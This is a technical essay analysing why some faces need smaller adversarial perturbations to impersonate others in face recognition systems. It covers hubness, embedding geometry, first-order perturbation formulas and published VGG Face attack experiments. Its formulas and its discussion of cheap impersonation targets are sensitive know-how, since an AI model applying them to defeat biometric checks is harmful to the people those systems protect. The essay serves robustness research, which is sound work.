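In the example, the squared distance from a face x to a random person has mean ‖x − m‖² + 128 and standard deviation √(256 + 4‖x − m‖²). The mean is about 226 and the standard deviation 25 for the typical face, compared with about 289 and 30 for the distinctive face. A person is within a distance of 12 if the squared distance is below 144, which is about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean for the typical face and 4.8 for the distinctive one. The exact distribution gives probabilities of roughly one in 7,000 and one in 340 million. In a system with 10,000 people enrolled, the typical face would have one or two people within a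 distance of 12 on average, while the distinctive face would almost certainly have none.

This ratio is nearly 50,000 to 1, though the two faces' root mean square distances to others differ by only 13%. The effort of an attack depends on distance, not on how many people are nearby. Among 10,000 people, we would expect to find one within about 11.9 of the typical face and one within about 13.8 of the distinctive face. With a threshold of 10, the attackers would have to cover the remaining 1.9 and 3.8. Choosing the target makes impersonation easier for both attackers, but it increases the distinctive face's disadvantage in relative terms, from 40% farther to twice as far.

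### Hubs

Researchers who study search in large data collections call this imbalance hubness. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) defines it using N_k(x), the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k(x) over all points is always about k. In a space with few dimensions, most points have a count near that average. In a space with many dimensions, a few points, called hubs, are among the k nearest neighbours of a very large number of other points, while many points are among the nearest neighbours of few or none.

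They generated 10,000 random points from a normal distribution, with k = 5, and measured the skewness of the counts. Skewness is zero if the counts are symmetrical around their average and rises as a few points have much higher counts than the rest. It was 0.118 with 3 dimensions, 2.055 with 20 and 19.210 with 100. With 20 and with 100 dimensions, the hubs were the points nearest the mean, and the rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean was about −0.87. With 3 dimensions there was practically no relationship (−0.05).

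Radovanović and colleagues' explanation is similar to the 128-dimension example. As dimensions are added, the average distance from the mean grows roughly as the square root of their number, while the standard deviation stays near 0.71. Some points are therefore always about 1.4, or two standard deviations, closer to the mean than usual. These points are also closer to other points on average, and Radovanović and colleagues proved that this advantage grows with the number of dimensions, once that number is large enough. The distances from any one point to all the others don't become more spread out to offset the advantage, so even a small, consistent advantage is enough to put the same few points on many nearest-neighbour lists.

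This fits the typicality paradox well. Radovanović and colleagues observe that, with many dimensions, a hub is itself a kind of outlier, because so few points are that close to the centre. For faces, this means that an ordinary-looking person who resembles a great many others would be rare. Radovanović and colleagues also list Doddington and colleagues' work on speakers, which introduced the lambs and wolves, among earlier reports of the same phenomenon.

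A typical face can have far more neighbours than a distinctive one even when neighbours are defined by a fixed distance, as they are in face recognition with a threshold. In the example, the typical face had nearly 50,000 times as many people within 12 as the distinctive face. Radovanović and colleagues write that hubness does not occur under this definition. That is true for points spread evenly through a space, where every point has about the same number of others within reach, but not for every population. A fixed distance does make closeness mutual, since A is within reach of B only if B is within reach of A. On nearest-neighbour lists, A can be the closest match for hundreds of people without being especially close to any of them. Hubs in the strict sense are thus mainly a problem for identification systems that return the nearest person, while a verification system is exposed only to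 people within its threshold.

Radovanović and colleagues also examined 50 real datasets. Their list of sources covers general machine learning data, gene activity and text, but no faces. Skewness rose with the number of dimensions (a rank correlation of 0.62), and more strongly with an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively used (0.80). In most of the datasets, hubs were close to the centre of their own cluster rather than to the overall mean. In one set of 2,000 items with 216 measurements each, an item's count had a correlation of −0.11 with its distance from the overall mean and −0.69 with its distance from the nearest cluster centre. If face embeddings behave like this, a person's distance from the overall mean could be a poor guide to how many close neighbours they have.

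### Embeddings compared by angle

The example used Euclidean distance in a space where embeddings can have any length. Many current systems compare only the directions of embeddings, which can remove most of the effect.

Scale every embedding to length one, and let μ be the mean of these scaled embeddings. The cosine similarity between x and a random person Y is then x·Y, and its average over the population is x·μ. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and x has length one, so

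−‖μ‖ ≤ average similarity of x to others ≤ ‖μ‖

If the embeddings point in all directions equally, they cancel out and μ is zero. Every face then has the same average similarity to the population and the same distance, 1, from the mean, so no face is more typical than any other by either measure. If μ is long, faces whose embeddings point in its direction have a higher average similarity to the population than other faces do.

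The squared length of μ is the average cosine similarity between two random people, so averaging a representative set of impostor scores and taking the square root gives its length. If the average is 0.01, μ has length 0.1.

The differences between people are likely to be even smaller than the limits of ±‖μ‖ allow. Suppose an embedding has 512 dimensions, μ has length 0.1, and the embeddings are otherwise spread evenly. Someone two standard deviations more typical than average would have an average similarity of about 0.019 to the rest of the population, and someone two standard deviations less typical would have about 0.001, which correspond to angles of 88.9 and 89.9 degrees. To reach the ArcFace threshold of 73.5 degrees used by Yang and colleagues, the more typical person's embedding would have to move 15.4 degrees and the less typical person's 16.4, about 7% more. Differences between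 photographs could easily hide an effect of that size.

Scaling embeddings to length one also shrinks hubs. Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs when they compared normally distributed points by cosine, because no direction is more central than any other. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, a 2023 paper on sentence embeddings, includes a similar demonstration with 10 neighbours, in which scaling reduced the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37 for the highest-dimensional set of normally distributed points. Both demonstrations used points centred on the origin, and scaling alone wouldn't help as much if all the embeddings pointed in roughly the same direction. *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs* (Suzuki, Hara and colleagues, 2013) addresses that case by shifting the data so that its mean lies at the origin.

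A mean of zero doesn't always prevent hubs either. Two tight groups on opposite sides of the sphere have a mean of zero, yet every member has many close neighbours. Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Hubs and Hyperspheres*, proved that a uniform distribution over the sphere has both a mean of zero and the same density everywhere, which removes both causes of hubs. They also point out that spreading points uniformly, with no other constraint, would probably break up the groups that a classifier needs, so their method balances uniformity against keeping similar pictures together. The same conflict arises in a face network, which has to keep different pictures of one person close together and will tend to place lookalikes near each other as well.

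Even if faces were spread uniformly through the space, some would by chance have closer neighbours than others and be easier to use in an attack. Distance from the average would not predict which ones. Radovanović and colleagues cite earlier results for settings without a centre, in which the number of points that have a given point as their nearest neighbour approaches a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. About 37% of points would then be no other point's nearest neighbour, and a few would be the nearest neighbour of four or more.

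### What trained networks seem to do

In 2016, Rozsa and colleagues used a cosine distance threshold of 0.1544 for VGG Face, which means that one impostor comparison in 1,000 had a similarity of at least 0.846, or an angle of 32 degrees or less. The ArcFace threshold of 73.5 degrees corresponds to a similarity of only 0.284. The two studies chose their thresholds by different rules, but such a large gap suggests that VGG Face places strangers in broadly similar directions, which would make μ long. In that case, typicality could have mattered far more on VGG Face than it can on a network like ArcFace. This is a guess, because the threshold describes only the most similar strangers. The average of Rozsa and colleagues' 341 million impostor scores would settle it.

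General image networks have hubs, though much weaker ones than those found among random points in 100 dimensions. *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, measured hubs in several networks using lists of each picture's five nearest neighbours (k = 5). Hubs were weakest in DINOv2, a network that produces 1,024 numbers per picture, when it was tested on ImageNet photographs. Even there, the top 1% of pictures appeared on more than four times as many lists as the average picture, and 10% appeared on none. Without hubs, the top 1% would appear on slightly more than twice as many lists as average, and fewer than 1% would appear on none. These networks weren't trained to tell people apart, so the figures only show that hubs occur in ordinary trained networks.

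Face networks may do better because their training pushes different people apart. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) argue that current models are trained for the largest possible margin between identities, which spreads them across the whole space. They tested six models, including ArcFace, against "master faces", artificial faces that other researchers had designed to match as many people as possible. At a false match rate of 0.001, the master faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of identities, compared with the 17–22% that their designers had reported on older networks.

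The contrast is weaker evidence for an even spread than it looks. The designers had optimised the master faces for the older networks, and Terhörst and colleagues did not re-optimise them for the six new models. A face in a crowded region of one network can fall in an empty region of another, even if the second network also has crowded regions. The low match rates therefore show that the old master faces don't transfer well, but not how evenly the newer networks spread people out.

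## Does a shorter distance between faces mean a smaller change to the image?

An attacker changes pixels rather than embeddings. Even if a typical face's embedding doesn't have to move as far as a distinctive one's, Rozsa, Günther and Boult's explanation works only if the shorter distance also requires a smaller perturbation. It would if the same change to the image moved every face's embedding about equally far, but ordinary training doesn't enforce that, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

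### A formula for small changes

Let J be the Jacobian of the network f at the picture x. This is a table of slopes, with one row per embedding coordinate and one column per pixel value. For a small perturbation η,

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + Jη

Let u be the vector of length one that points from the picture's embedding to the target template. To first order, only movement along u brings the embedding closer to the target. The embedding moves u·(Jη) in that direction, which equals g·η, where g = Jᵀu. The vector g has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the embedding approaches the target as that pixel value rises.

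An impersonator with a distance r left to cover needs g·η = r. The shortest η that achieves this points in the same direction as g, so the smallest L2 perturbation is

‖η‖₂ ≈ r / ‖g‖₂

The length ‖g‖₂ is the sensitivity of the embedding in the direction of the target. If the attacker wants to keep the L-infinity norm small instead, the best method is to change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, whichever helps. This gives

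‖η‖∞ ≈ r / ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. Dodging follows the same formulas, with u pointing away from the person's own template and r equal to the distance left to the threshold.

The two norms can rank faces differently. In a colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels, ‖g‖₁ is 194 times ‖g‖₂ if all the entries of g are equally large, but equal to it if only one entry is nonzero. Neither formula applies to PASS, which also depends on the texture of the original picture.

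The nearest person isn't always the one who takes the smallest perturbation to impersonate, because a picture can be more sensitive in the direction of one person than another. If one target is 2 away from matching and the picture's sensitivity towards it is 1, the perturbation needed is 2. A second target that is 3 away, with a sensitivity of 2, needs a perturbation of only 1.5.

### How a distinctive face can be cheaper

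In the earlier example with 128 dimensions and a threshold of 10, the typical face had a distance of 5.0 left to cover and the distinctive face 7.0. If both have a sensitivity of 2, they need perturbations of 2.5 and 3.5, which is consistent with the explanation. But if the distinctive face has a sensitivity of 4, it needs only 7.0 / 4 = 1.75 and becomes the easier face to attack.

If the distinctive face is more than 1.4 times as sensitive, the order reverses and the distinctive face needs the smaller change to the image. A much smaller difference in sensitivity is enough in a system that compares embeddings by angle. In the earlier example of such a system, the less typical person had only about 7% farther to go, so about 7% more sensitivity would cancel the extra distance.

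Differences in sensitivity can also hide the effect of typicality without reversing it. In the 128-dimension example, the average distance left to cover varies between people by about 8% (a standard deviation of 0.5 around 6.0). If sensitivity varied independently by 8%, the correlation between people's distances and their perturbation sizes would be about 0.7, falling to about 0.3 if sensitivity varied by 25%.

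Sensitivity and distance may not be independent, however, because some of what makes a face distinctive to the network could also make it easier to perturb. The distance between two embeddings is the network's response to the difference between two pictures, summed along the path from one picture to the other. The distinctive face's embedding is 17.0 from a random person's, and the typical face's is 15.0. If their pictures are equally far from that person's in pixel values, the network must respond about 13% more strongly, on average, along the path from the distinctive face. If the sensitivity at the original picture rose by the same proportion, the distinctive face's disadvantage would shrink from 40% to less than 25%.

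### Where the formula fails

The formula uses the slope at the original picture, but the slope changes as the attacker moves away from it. A perturbation that looked large enough can fall short, or a smaller one can succeed because the embedding starts to move faster. The slope at the start can even be zero. *FaceQAN* (Babnik, Peer and Štruc, 2022), a method for scoring picture quality, measures how far an attack can push an embedding from its starting point, where the gradient of the cosine distance is zero. It therefore adds a little random noise before starting the attack.

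The formula's best perturbation usually moves the embedding sideways as well as towards the target. If the typical face starts 15 from the target and moves 5 towards it and 5 sideways, it ends up 11.2 away, still outside the threshold of 10. Pixel values also have limits, so an attacker can't brighten a pixel that is already white.

A stricter version of the formula accounts for these problems by using L, the highest sensitivity in any direction at any picture the perturbation could reach. The perturbation must be at least r / L. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, define such a maximum, the local Lipschitz constant, for a system's output. If the sensitivity were 2 at the original picture and 4 at the worst point nearby, the estimated perturbation for the typical face would be 2.5 and the guaranteed minimum would be 1.25.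 *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in limits on sensitivity, uses the term "certificate" for a size of perturbation that provably can't change the decision on a given picture.

Certificates are hard to compute for ordinary networks. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) states that finding the exact distance to the nearest picture with a different result is NP-complete, which means no fast general method is known. Researchers can estimate this distance with the CLEVER score, which is quicker but gives no guarantee. Zhang and Sun point out that even a numerical estimate of the local Lipschitz constant often takes minutes for one picture.

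### Why sensitivity varies between pictures

Contrast alone could change the size of the perturbation needed by a factor of two. Suppose halving the contrast of any picture leaves its embedding unchanged. If a perturbation η works on the original, then η/2 works on the half-contrast copy, because adding η/2 to the copy gives the same image as adding η to the original and then halving the contrast. The copy therefore needs exactly half the perturbation, though it shows the same person and has the same embedding. Real networks are only roughly invariant to contrast, but designers want this invariance because lighting is little help in identifying a person.

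Poor picture quality probably raises sensitivity too. Babnik and colleagues built *FaceQAN* on the assumption that an attack can more easily disturb the embedding of a picture that is less useful for recognition. They make several slightly noisy copies of a picture and run an attack with the same settings on each, pushing its embedding away from the original. If μ is the average cosine similarity between the attacked copies and the original, and σ is its standard deviation, the score for stability is

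(μ + 1)/2 × (1 − σ)

This measures sensitivity almost directly, although it measures movement away from the original embedding rather than towards another person's. Babnik and colleagues then multiply the score by the similarity between the picture and its mirror image. This accounts for pose, because the similarity is high for a frontal face and falls as the head turns.

The combined score was competitive with seven other quality measures in tests on four datasets and four face networks, including ArcFace. This supports the assumption about quality, but the mirror image may account for part of the score's success. If the assumption is right, a distinctive person in a blurred photograph could be easier to attack than a typical person in a sharp one.

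Training data also matter. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) compared networks pre-trained on general photographs with one trained from scratch. After one pass through a set of face images, the pre-trained networks already showed differences in robustness between groups of people, while the other network showed almost none. Some of these early differences persisted to the end of training. Unusual faces are likely to be rare in training data, so their sensitivity might differ from that of common faces, but the experiment didn't test this.

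### Measurements on pictures of faces

Nanda and colleagues tested whether some groups' pictures are systematically closer to the decision boundary, the point where a network's answer changes. For each group, they calculated the share of pictures that the network classified correctly and that were more than a distance τ from the boundary. If this share falls faster for one group than for others as τ grows, that group is easier to attack. They used two attacks to find upper bounds on the distances and randomised smoothing to find lower bounds. Randomised smoothing averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of a picture and can guarantee, with high probability, that small changes to the picture won't alter the averaged answer.

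Their face networks estimated people's age rather than recognising individuals. On UTKFace, a set of face pictures labelled by age, gender and race, all the networks tested tended to be less robust for people aged 40 to 60 and people labelled Black. They were more robust for children up to 15 and people labelled Asian. The results for people aged 15 to 25 and over 60 differed between networks. Nanda and colleagues concluded that robustness depends on both the data and the network.

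Their measurements seem good enough to show whether a group is more or less robust than the rest. They compared the attacks and smoothing with exact distances, using a simple linear model for which these are easy to compute, on 151 groups from face and general image datasets. Each attack matched the exact distances on the direction of the difference in 125 cases, and smoothing matched in 101.

The study is only indirect evidence about face recognition. Its boundaries separate age groups, so a face near a boundary isn't necessarily close to another person's face. The smallest perturbation that works also depends on both the distance to the boundary and the network's sensitivity to changes in the picture, which Nanda and colleagues didn't measure separately. A group could be easy to attack because its members look close to another age group, because the network is more sensitive to their pictures,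 or both.

Two later studies of groups report success rates instead of smallest perturbations. *FIDA* (2026) describes a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with a network so that a particular change to a face triggers a wrong answer. The attack succeeded on 99.08% to 99.74% of pictures in four racial groups, which is too close to 100% to show whether any group needed a smaller change. *FairDeFace* (2025) tests methods of disguising faces for privacy. These methods worked more often against identification than verification, partly because a system with more people to choose from can choose wrongly in more ways. This fits the earlier point that neighbours matter for dodging in identification.

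Zhang and Sun measured the robustness of nine face recognition systems using both attacks and CLEVER scores, but they compared systems rather than people or pictures. The CLEVER scores agreed only moderately with the attack-based results, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.63 for the two pixel norms. One system was among the most robust to changes of pose but the least robust to added glasses, so sensitivity to one kind of change is a poor guide to sensitivity to another.

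### Changes that still look like a face

Distance between faces should better predict the size of the change needed if the attacker has to keep the picture looking like a natural face. An attacker who adds pixel noise can exploit any weakness in the network's response to thousands of separate pixel values, and those weaknesses may have little to do with how the person looks. An attacker who can only make face-like changes has far fewer options, and has to change the features that distinguish the two faces, which takes a larger change if the faces are less alike. A face generator also produces pictures of similar sharpness, which removes some of the variation in sensitivity due to picture quality. The expectation of a better prediction rests on this reasoning rather than on measurement.

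Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, came close to a test. They used StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces from lists of 512 numbers, and changed those numbers along five directions that alter pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. If δᵢ is the change in attribute i and εᵢ is the largest change that they judged to preserve identity, they measured the size of the whole change as

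√(Σ (δᵢ/εᵢ)²)

They considered the face to belong to the same person up to a size of 1. They set the values of εᵢ by inspecting generated pictures, so this limit is approximate.

They generated 100,000 identities, with one picture each, and tried to alter 5,000 of the faces so that the system would match them to somebody else (dodging in identification). With changes of size 1 or less, ArcFace still identified 84.9% of the faces correctly, and two versions of FaceNet identified 76.9% and 71.0%. All three networks were much more sensitive to eyeglasses than to smiles or gender.

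Results from the same attack with other size limits suggest that some identities are much easier to attack than others. On ArcFace, the attack succeeded on 1.7% of the faces at a size of 0.25 but failed on 4.1% at a size of 8, 32 times as large. In some of those failures, the search may have missed a change that would have worked. Beyond a size of 1, the altered face may also no longer look like the same person. Pérez and colleagues compared the networks and the attributes but didn't relate the differences between identities to how typical the faces were.

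Another experiment gives better evidence that close neighbours make a face easier to attack. Pérez and colleagues attacked the same 5,000 faces as they increased the number of identities in the system from 5,000 to one million. Accuracy under attack fell from around 85% to around 70%. The pictures stayed the same, and so did the sensitivities of their embeddings, so the likely cause is that more faces had a close neighbour. This supports the idea that a given face needs a smaller change when its neighbours are closer, but it doesn't show that typical faces need smaller changes than distinctive ones.

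They also used a second attack to search for the smallest change that works on each face. The average sizes were 3.17, 2.68 and 2.44, with ArcFace again the most robust. These figures are probably much too high, because on ArcFace the second attack found only three faces that failed at a size of 1 or less, while the first attack had found about 755.

A preprint of the study, *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022), shows how much the result depends on the search. With 20 random starts for each target, trying 20 target identities instead of one reduced the average perturbation size from 4.5 to 2.6. This reduction could come from finding a closer neighbour or from searching more, since going from one random start to 20 with a single target reduced the average from 22.1 to 4.5. Comparing identities would require a search thorough enough that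 its failures don't hide the differences between faces.

Pérez and colleagues used randomised smoothing to compute guarantees for 500 identities. Few faces had a guarantee that covered the whole range of changes they considered identity-preserving. They took this to mean that stronger attacks would succeed, but a guarantee is only a lower bound, so a face without one may still be hard to attack.

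### Networks designed to resist attacks

Some networks limit sensitivity by design. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the distance between two embeddings never exceeds the L2 distance between the two pictures, so no sensitivity can exceed 1. If the network in the 128-dimension example were 1-Lipschitz, impersonation would take a perturbation of at least 5.0 from the typical face and at least 7.0 from the distinctive face. The guaranteed minimum would then be smaller for the face with the shorter distance, as the explanation requires.

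The actual perturbation sizes might not, because limiting the sensitivities doesn't make them equal. If the typical face had a sensitivity of 0.5 and the distinctive one 0.9, the estimated perturbations would be 10.0 and 7.8, so the distinctive face would again need the smaller change.

*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) gives a similar guarantee for systems that return the nearest match, though the paper isn't about faces. Let m be the distance to the nearest example of another class, minus the distance to the nearest example of the correct class. To change the match, the perturbation must be at least m/2. The minimum is half of m because one movement can bring the embedding closer to the wrong example while also taking it farther from the right one. If a person's own template is 0.4 away and the nearest other template is 1.2 away, the perturbation must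 be at least (1.2 − 0.4)/2 = 0.4.

When embeddings are compared by angle, the guaranteed minimum change to the image again depends on the picture, through the length of its embedding before scaling. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* that a 1-Lipschitz face network can guarantee its decisions, even for people it never saw in training, against changes up to a size proportional to this length. This is because turning a vector of length n through an angle θ of up to 90 degrees requires moving it by at least n sin θ. If two embeddings with lengths of 10 and 20 both had to turn 11.5 degrees to change the decision, the guaranteed minimums would be 2.0 and 4.0. Paik and colleagues also found that applying existing training methods to typical face systems gave only very small guarantees, and proposed a different training method to increase them.

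Adversarial training is a more common defence. The developer adds perturbed pictures during training and teaches the network to treat them like the originals, which discourages high sensitivity without strictly limiting it. If this also makes sensitivity more equal across faces, distance should predict perturbation size better than it does on ordinary networks. None of the studies above tested this prediction. It could fail if training reduces sensitivity mostly for common kinds of faces, or if it also brings different people's embeddings closer together.

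The networks needed for a test already exist. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) used adversarially trained face models from the public library that accompanies *RobFR*. An experimenter could run the same pairs of pictures through an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and measure the smallest perturbation needed, the distance left to cover and the sensitivity for each pair. They could then check whether distance alone predicts the size of that perturbation better on one network than on the other.

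## Impersonation experiments: which attackers need the smallest perturbations

Two studies that attacked VGG Face, a network from 2015, found that the size of the perturbation needed for impersonation differs greatly between attackers. Neither measured how typical the attackers' faces were, so causes other than typicality could also explain the differences.

### Twelve actors and up to 2,622 targets

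Rozsa and colleagues used twelve well-known actors as attackers, with one photograph each. Six were among the 2,622 people in the VGG Face dataset, so the network had learned to recognise them, and six were outsiders. The researchers picked the people and photographs by hand for diversity. For the six in the dataset, they used only photographs that every system in the experiment recognised correctly. Each attacker tried to impersonate everyone else in the dataset, which gave the outsiders 2,622 targets and the six in the dataset 2,621.

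The attack changed a photograph in small steps and stopped as soon as the system classified it as the target. An attempt counted as a failure if it hadn't succeeded after 500 steps. Stopping at the first success kept the perturbation small, and PASS measured how visible it was.

Rozsa and colleagues ran the attack in four ways. Two targeted the complete VGG Face network, which classifies each face as one of 2,622 people without using templates or a match threshold. One of these worked on the network's final layer, and the other moved the embedding towards the target's template until the network classified the image as the target. The remaining two targeted systems that compare embeddings with templates, by Euclidean or cosine distance, at a false match rate of 0.001.

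The table gives each attacker's mean PASS in the two attacks on the complete network. A lower score means a more visible perturbation.

| Attacker | In the dataset | Attack on the final layer | Attack through the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh Laurie | yes | 0.9606 | 0.9697 |
| Idris Elba | yes | 0.9643 | 0.9686 |
| Kristen Bell | yes | 0.9704 | 0.9821 |
| Naomi Watts | no | 0.9721 | 0.9823 |
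| Penelope Cruz | no | 0.9745 | 0.9867 |
| Thandie Newton | yes | 0.9792 | 0.9849 |
| Kate Beckinsale | yes | 0.9804 | 0.9840 |
| Daniel Craig | yes | 0.9833 | 0.9846 |
| Pierce Brosnan | no | 0.9835 | 0.9808 |
| Denzel Washington | no | 0.9866 | 0.9839 |
| Halle Berry | no | 0.9913 | 0.9918 |
| Ewan McGregor | no | 0.9925 | 0.9936 |

McGregor and Berry also scored highest of the six outsiders on both systems that use templates. With cosine distance, they scored 0.9957 and 0.9955, while Watts scored lowest at 0.9891. The outsiders reached every target on these systems, and their perturbations were less visible than on the complete network.

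Rozsa and colleagues believed the differences between attackers were "normal" because some faces are closer to the average than others. They gave Laurie as an example of a characteristic face and were not surprised by his low scores. They called Berry and McGregor "wolves".

A wolf in Doddington's sense gets mistaken for other people without altering anything. To show that Berry and McGregor are wolves, one would have to count the templates that their original photographs match and compare the counts with the average of about 2.6. Rozsa and colleagues did not report these counts for the two actors.

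### The face or the photograph

Rozsa and colleagues judged Laurie's face by eye and offered the explanation after seeing the scores. They had the templates of all 2,622 people, so they could have calculated each attacker's distance from the mean template without running any more attacks. They also don't discuss Elba, who scored about as low as Laurie in the first attack and slightly lower in the second. His face may well be distinctive to the network too, but if a low score is the only evidence that a face is distinctive, no result could count against the explanation.

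The experiment also included only twelve faces, which is a small sample for a claim about differences between faces. More than 2,500 successful attacks per person make each average very precise (the standard error of Laurie's is only about 0.0004), but they don't increase the number of faces being compared. Even if someone measured the typicality of all twelve, its correlation with PASS would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

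The order of the attackers also changes between the two attacks. Brosnan has the fourth-highest score in the first and the third-lowest in the second, while Cruz goes from fifth-lowest to third-highest. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.69. The photographs and the targets were the same both times, so typicality can't explain the changes. Only the extremes are stable, with Laurie and Elba at the bottom and Berry and McGregor at the top.

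The stable extremes could come from the photographs, because each person had the same one throughout and PASS depends on a picture's texture. Suppose that the perturbation is unrelated to the picture and has a standard deviation of s, and that the original pixel values within a small window have a standard deviation of σ. If we ignore the constants in the formula and any change in average brightness, the structural similarity in that window is

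1 / (1 + s²/(2σ²))

Laurie's score of 0.9606 corresponds to an s/σ of about 0.29, and McGregor's score of 0.9925 to about 0.12. If their photographs had equal texture, Laurie's perturbations would be about 2.3 times as strong as McGregor's. But identical perturbations would produce the same two scores if McGregor's photograph had 2.3 times as much texture as Laurie's.

A difference in overall contrast wouldn't have this effect. If the network's output doesn't depend on contrast, halving the contrast halves both s and σ, so PASS stays the same. Texture is misleading when it doesn't affect the network's output, as is perhaps the case with a busy background or patterned clothing. PASS also uses greyscale versions of the pictures, so it doesn't measure colour changes that leave brightness unchanged.

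Whether an attacker was in the dataset may also matter. Rozsa and colleagues saw no trend separating the two groups, but the six attackers from outside the dataset averaged 0.983 in the first attack and 0.987 in the second, while the six from the dataset averaged 0.973 and 0.979. With six people in each group, this difference could be chance, although the two lowest scorers came from the dataset and the two highest from outside it. The researchers had also cropped the outsiders' photographs by hand.

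The way the complete network picks a name is also a reason to expect such a gap. It outputs the person with the highest score, so an attacker who is already one of the people it can identify has to dodge recognition as well as impersonate the target. Hugh Laurie's altered picture had to score higher as the target than as Laurie himself. McGregor and Berry were not among the people the network could identify, so they had no score of their own to beat.

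### Targets that no attacker could reach

On the complete network, each attacker failed to impersonate between 41 and 45 targets, about 1.6% of the total. All twelve attackers failed on largely the same targets. Rozsa and colleagues conjectured that the network has trouble recognising these people at all, and called them "goats".

This is plausible, because the outsiders reached everyone's template on the other two systems. The obstacle therefore seems to be the network's final layer, not the position of those people's templates. An easy check would be how often the network recognises unaltered photographs of the same 41 to 45 people, but Rozsa and colleagues didn't report this. Unlike among Doddington's speakers, being hard to recognise and being hard to impersonate could go together in a network that names people, because both would follow if the network rarely produces a person's name.

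The failures tell us almost nothing about the attackers. Laurie failed on 41 targets in the first attack, and so did McGregor and Berry.

### When the average face comes from a mostly white dataset

Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, attacked the same complete network with many more attackers. They measured each perturbation by its root mean square error per pixel, which they called the noise level, and judged perturbations above a level of 2 easy to see. Their attack also worked in small steps, starting from one photograph and stopping when the network classified the image as the target.

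Li and colleagues compared three attackers by the share of other people in the dataset that each could impersonate within a noise level of 2. The actress Abbie Cornish could impersonate 58%, the actor Aaron Yoo 17.7% and the composer A.R. Rahman 6.5%. The average was 39.9% across ten random samples of 100 people, where everyone in each sample tried to impersonate everyone else. The researchers described Cornish as white, Yoo as Asian and Rahman as Indian, and suggested that the differences could arise because the dataset contains more white people than people of other races.

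This fits the claim about typical faces if "average" means the average of the training set. In a mostly white dataset, the mean template probably lies closer to most white faces than to most others. Cornish would then be fairly typical and Rahman distinctive, even if Rahman's face is ordinary for an Indian man. By the formula given earlier, Cornish's average squared distance to the other people in the dataset would be smaller than Rahman's.

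The difference in perturbation size is probably smaller than the gap between 58% and 6.5% suggests. In the random samples, average success rose from 10.4% at a noise level of 1.5 to 39.9% at 2, so a third more noise nearly quadrupled it. If the noise needed follows a normal distribution, these two figures imply a mean of about 2.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. With the same spread for each attacker, the noise level needed to reach half the targets would be about 1.9 for Cornish, 2.5 for Yoo and 2.8 for Rahman. Rahman would therefore need about 45% more noise than Cornish, although their success rates differ by a factor of about nine.

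A 45% difference could have several causes. One is again the photograph, because its contrast affects the noise level much more than it affects PASS. If the network ignores contrast, a photograph with 45% more contrast needs 45% more noise, whoever is in it. The network had also learned to recognise all three attackers, and making it stop recognising them would have been harder for some than for others. It may also respond less strongly to changes in kinds of faces that were rare in its training data.

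A shortage of people who look like Rahman may be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. Li and colleagues found that young white men could impersonate young Black men 31.85% of the time at a noise level of 2. If everyone in the dataset had been that hard for Rahman to impersonate, he would still have succeeded with about 32% of them, not 6.5%. His face may have been unusually far from the others, or his photograph unusually hard to use.

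The twelve actors don't show the same pattern. The four Black actors (Elba, Newton, Washington and Berry) had an average PASS of 0.980 in the first attack and 0.982 in the second, compared with 0.977 and 0.983 for the other eight. Four people are too few to rule out a disadvantage, and PASS measures something different from the noise level. But skin colour alone doesn't determine who finds impersonation easy on this network, since Berry was among those who found it easiest and Elba among those who found it hardest.

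In another experiment, Li and colleagues searched for a single perturbation that would work on several photographs of the same attacker. For the writer Michael Crichton, the noise level rose from 1.75 with one photograph to 3.60 with two and 7.89 with three. On average, the success rate within a noise level of 2 fell from 39.9% with one photograph to 2.28% with two and 0.6% with three. So the pixel changes that work on one photograph of a person mostly don't work on another.

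This doesn't show whether the size of the perturbation also varies between photographs of one person. Neither study ran the experiment needed to find out, which is to attack several photographs of each person separately and check whether the sizes differ more between people than between photographs of the same person.

The perturbations were also specific to the network. Li and colleagues tried 10,000 of the altered pictures on AlexNet, an older design that they had retrained on the same faces. AlexNet misidentified most of them, but never as the intended target. Standard noise filters did not protect VGG Face, which still identified all 100 filtered pictures as their intended targets.

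### People who look alike

The evidence that an attacker does better against a similar-looking target is stronger than the evidence about typicality. Starting from one photograph of Crichton, Li and colleagues needed a noise level of 0.88 to impersonate the actor A.J. Buckley, 1.65 for the comedian Adam Buxton and 2.26 for the actor Boris Kodjoe. Crichton's typicality and the contrast of his photograph were the same in all three cases, so the differences must come from the targets or from the network's sensitivity in their directions.

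They also published the noise levels for four attackers, all men with pale skin, against the same ten targets. The 40 values range from 1.23 to 5.96, but the attackers' averages range only from 1.94 to 2.32. The choice of attacker accounts for only about 3% of the variance and the choice of target for about 35%. The remaining 62% depends on the particular pair. For example, impersonating one target required a noise level of 1.78 for one attacker and 5.96 for another.

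This is a problem for any account in which some faces are good for attacks regardless of the target. If typicality were the main influence, the same attackers should do well against most targets. But the four attackers may have been about equally typical of a mostly white dataset, and their averages would then be similar even if typicality matters a great deal in general. A sample that included Cornish and Rahman would have shown a larger difference between attackers.

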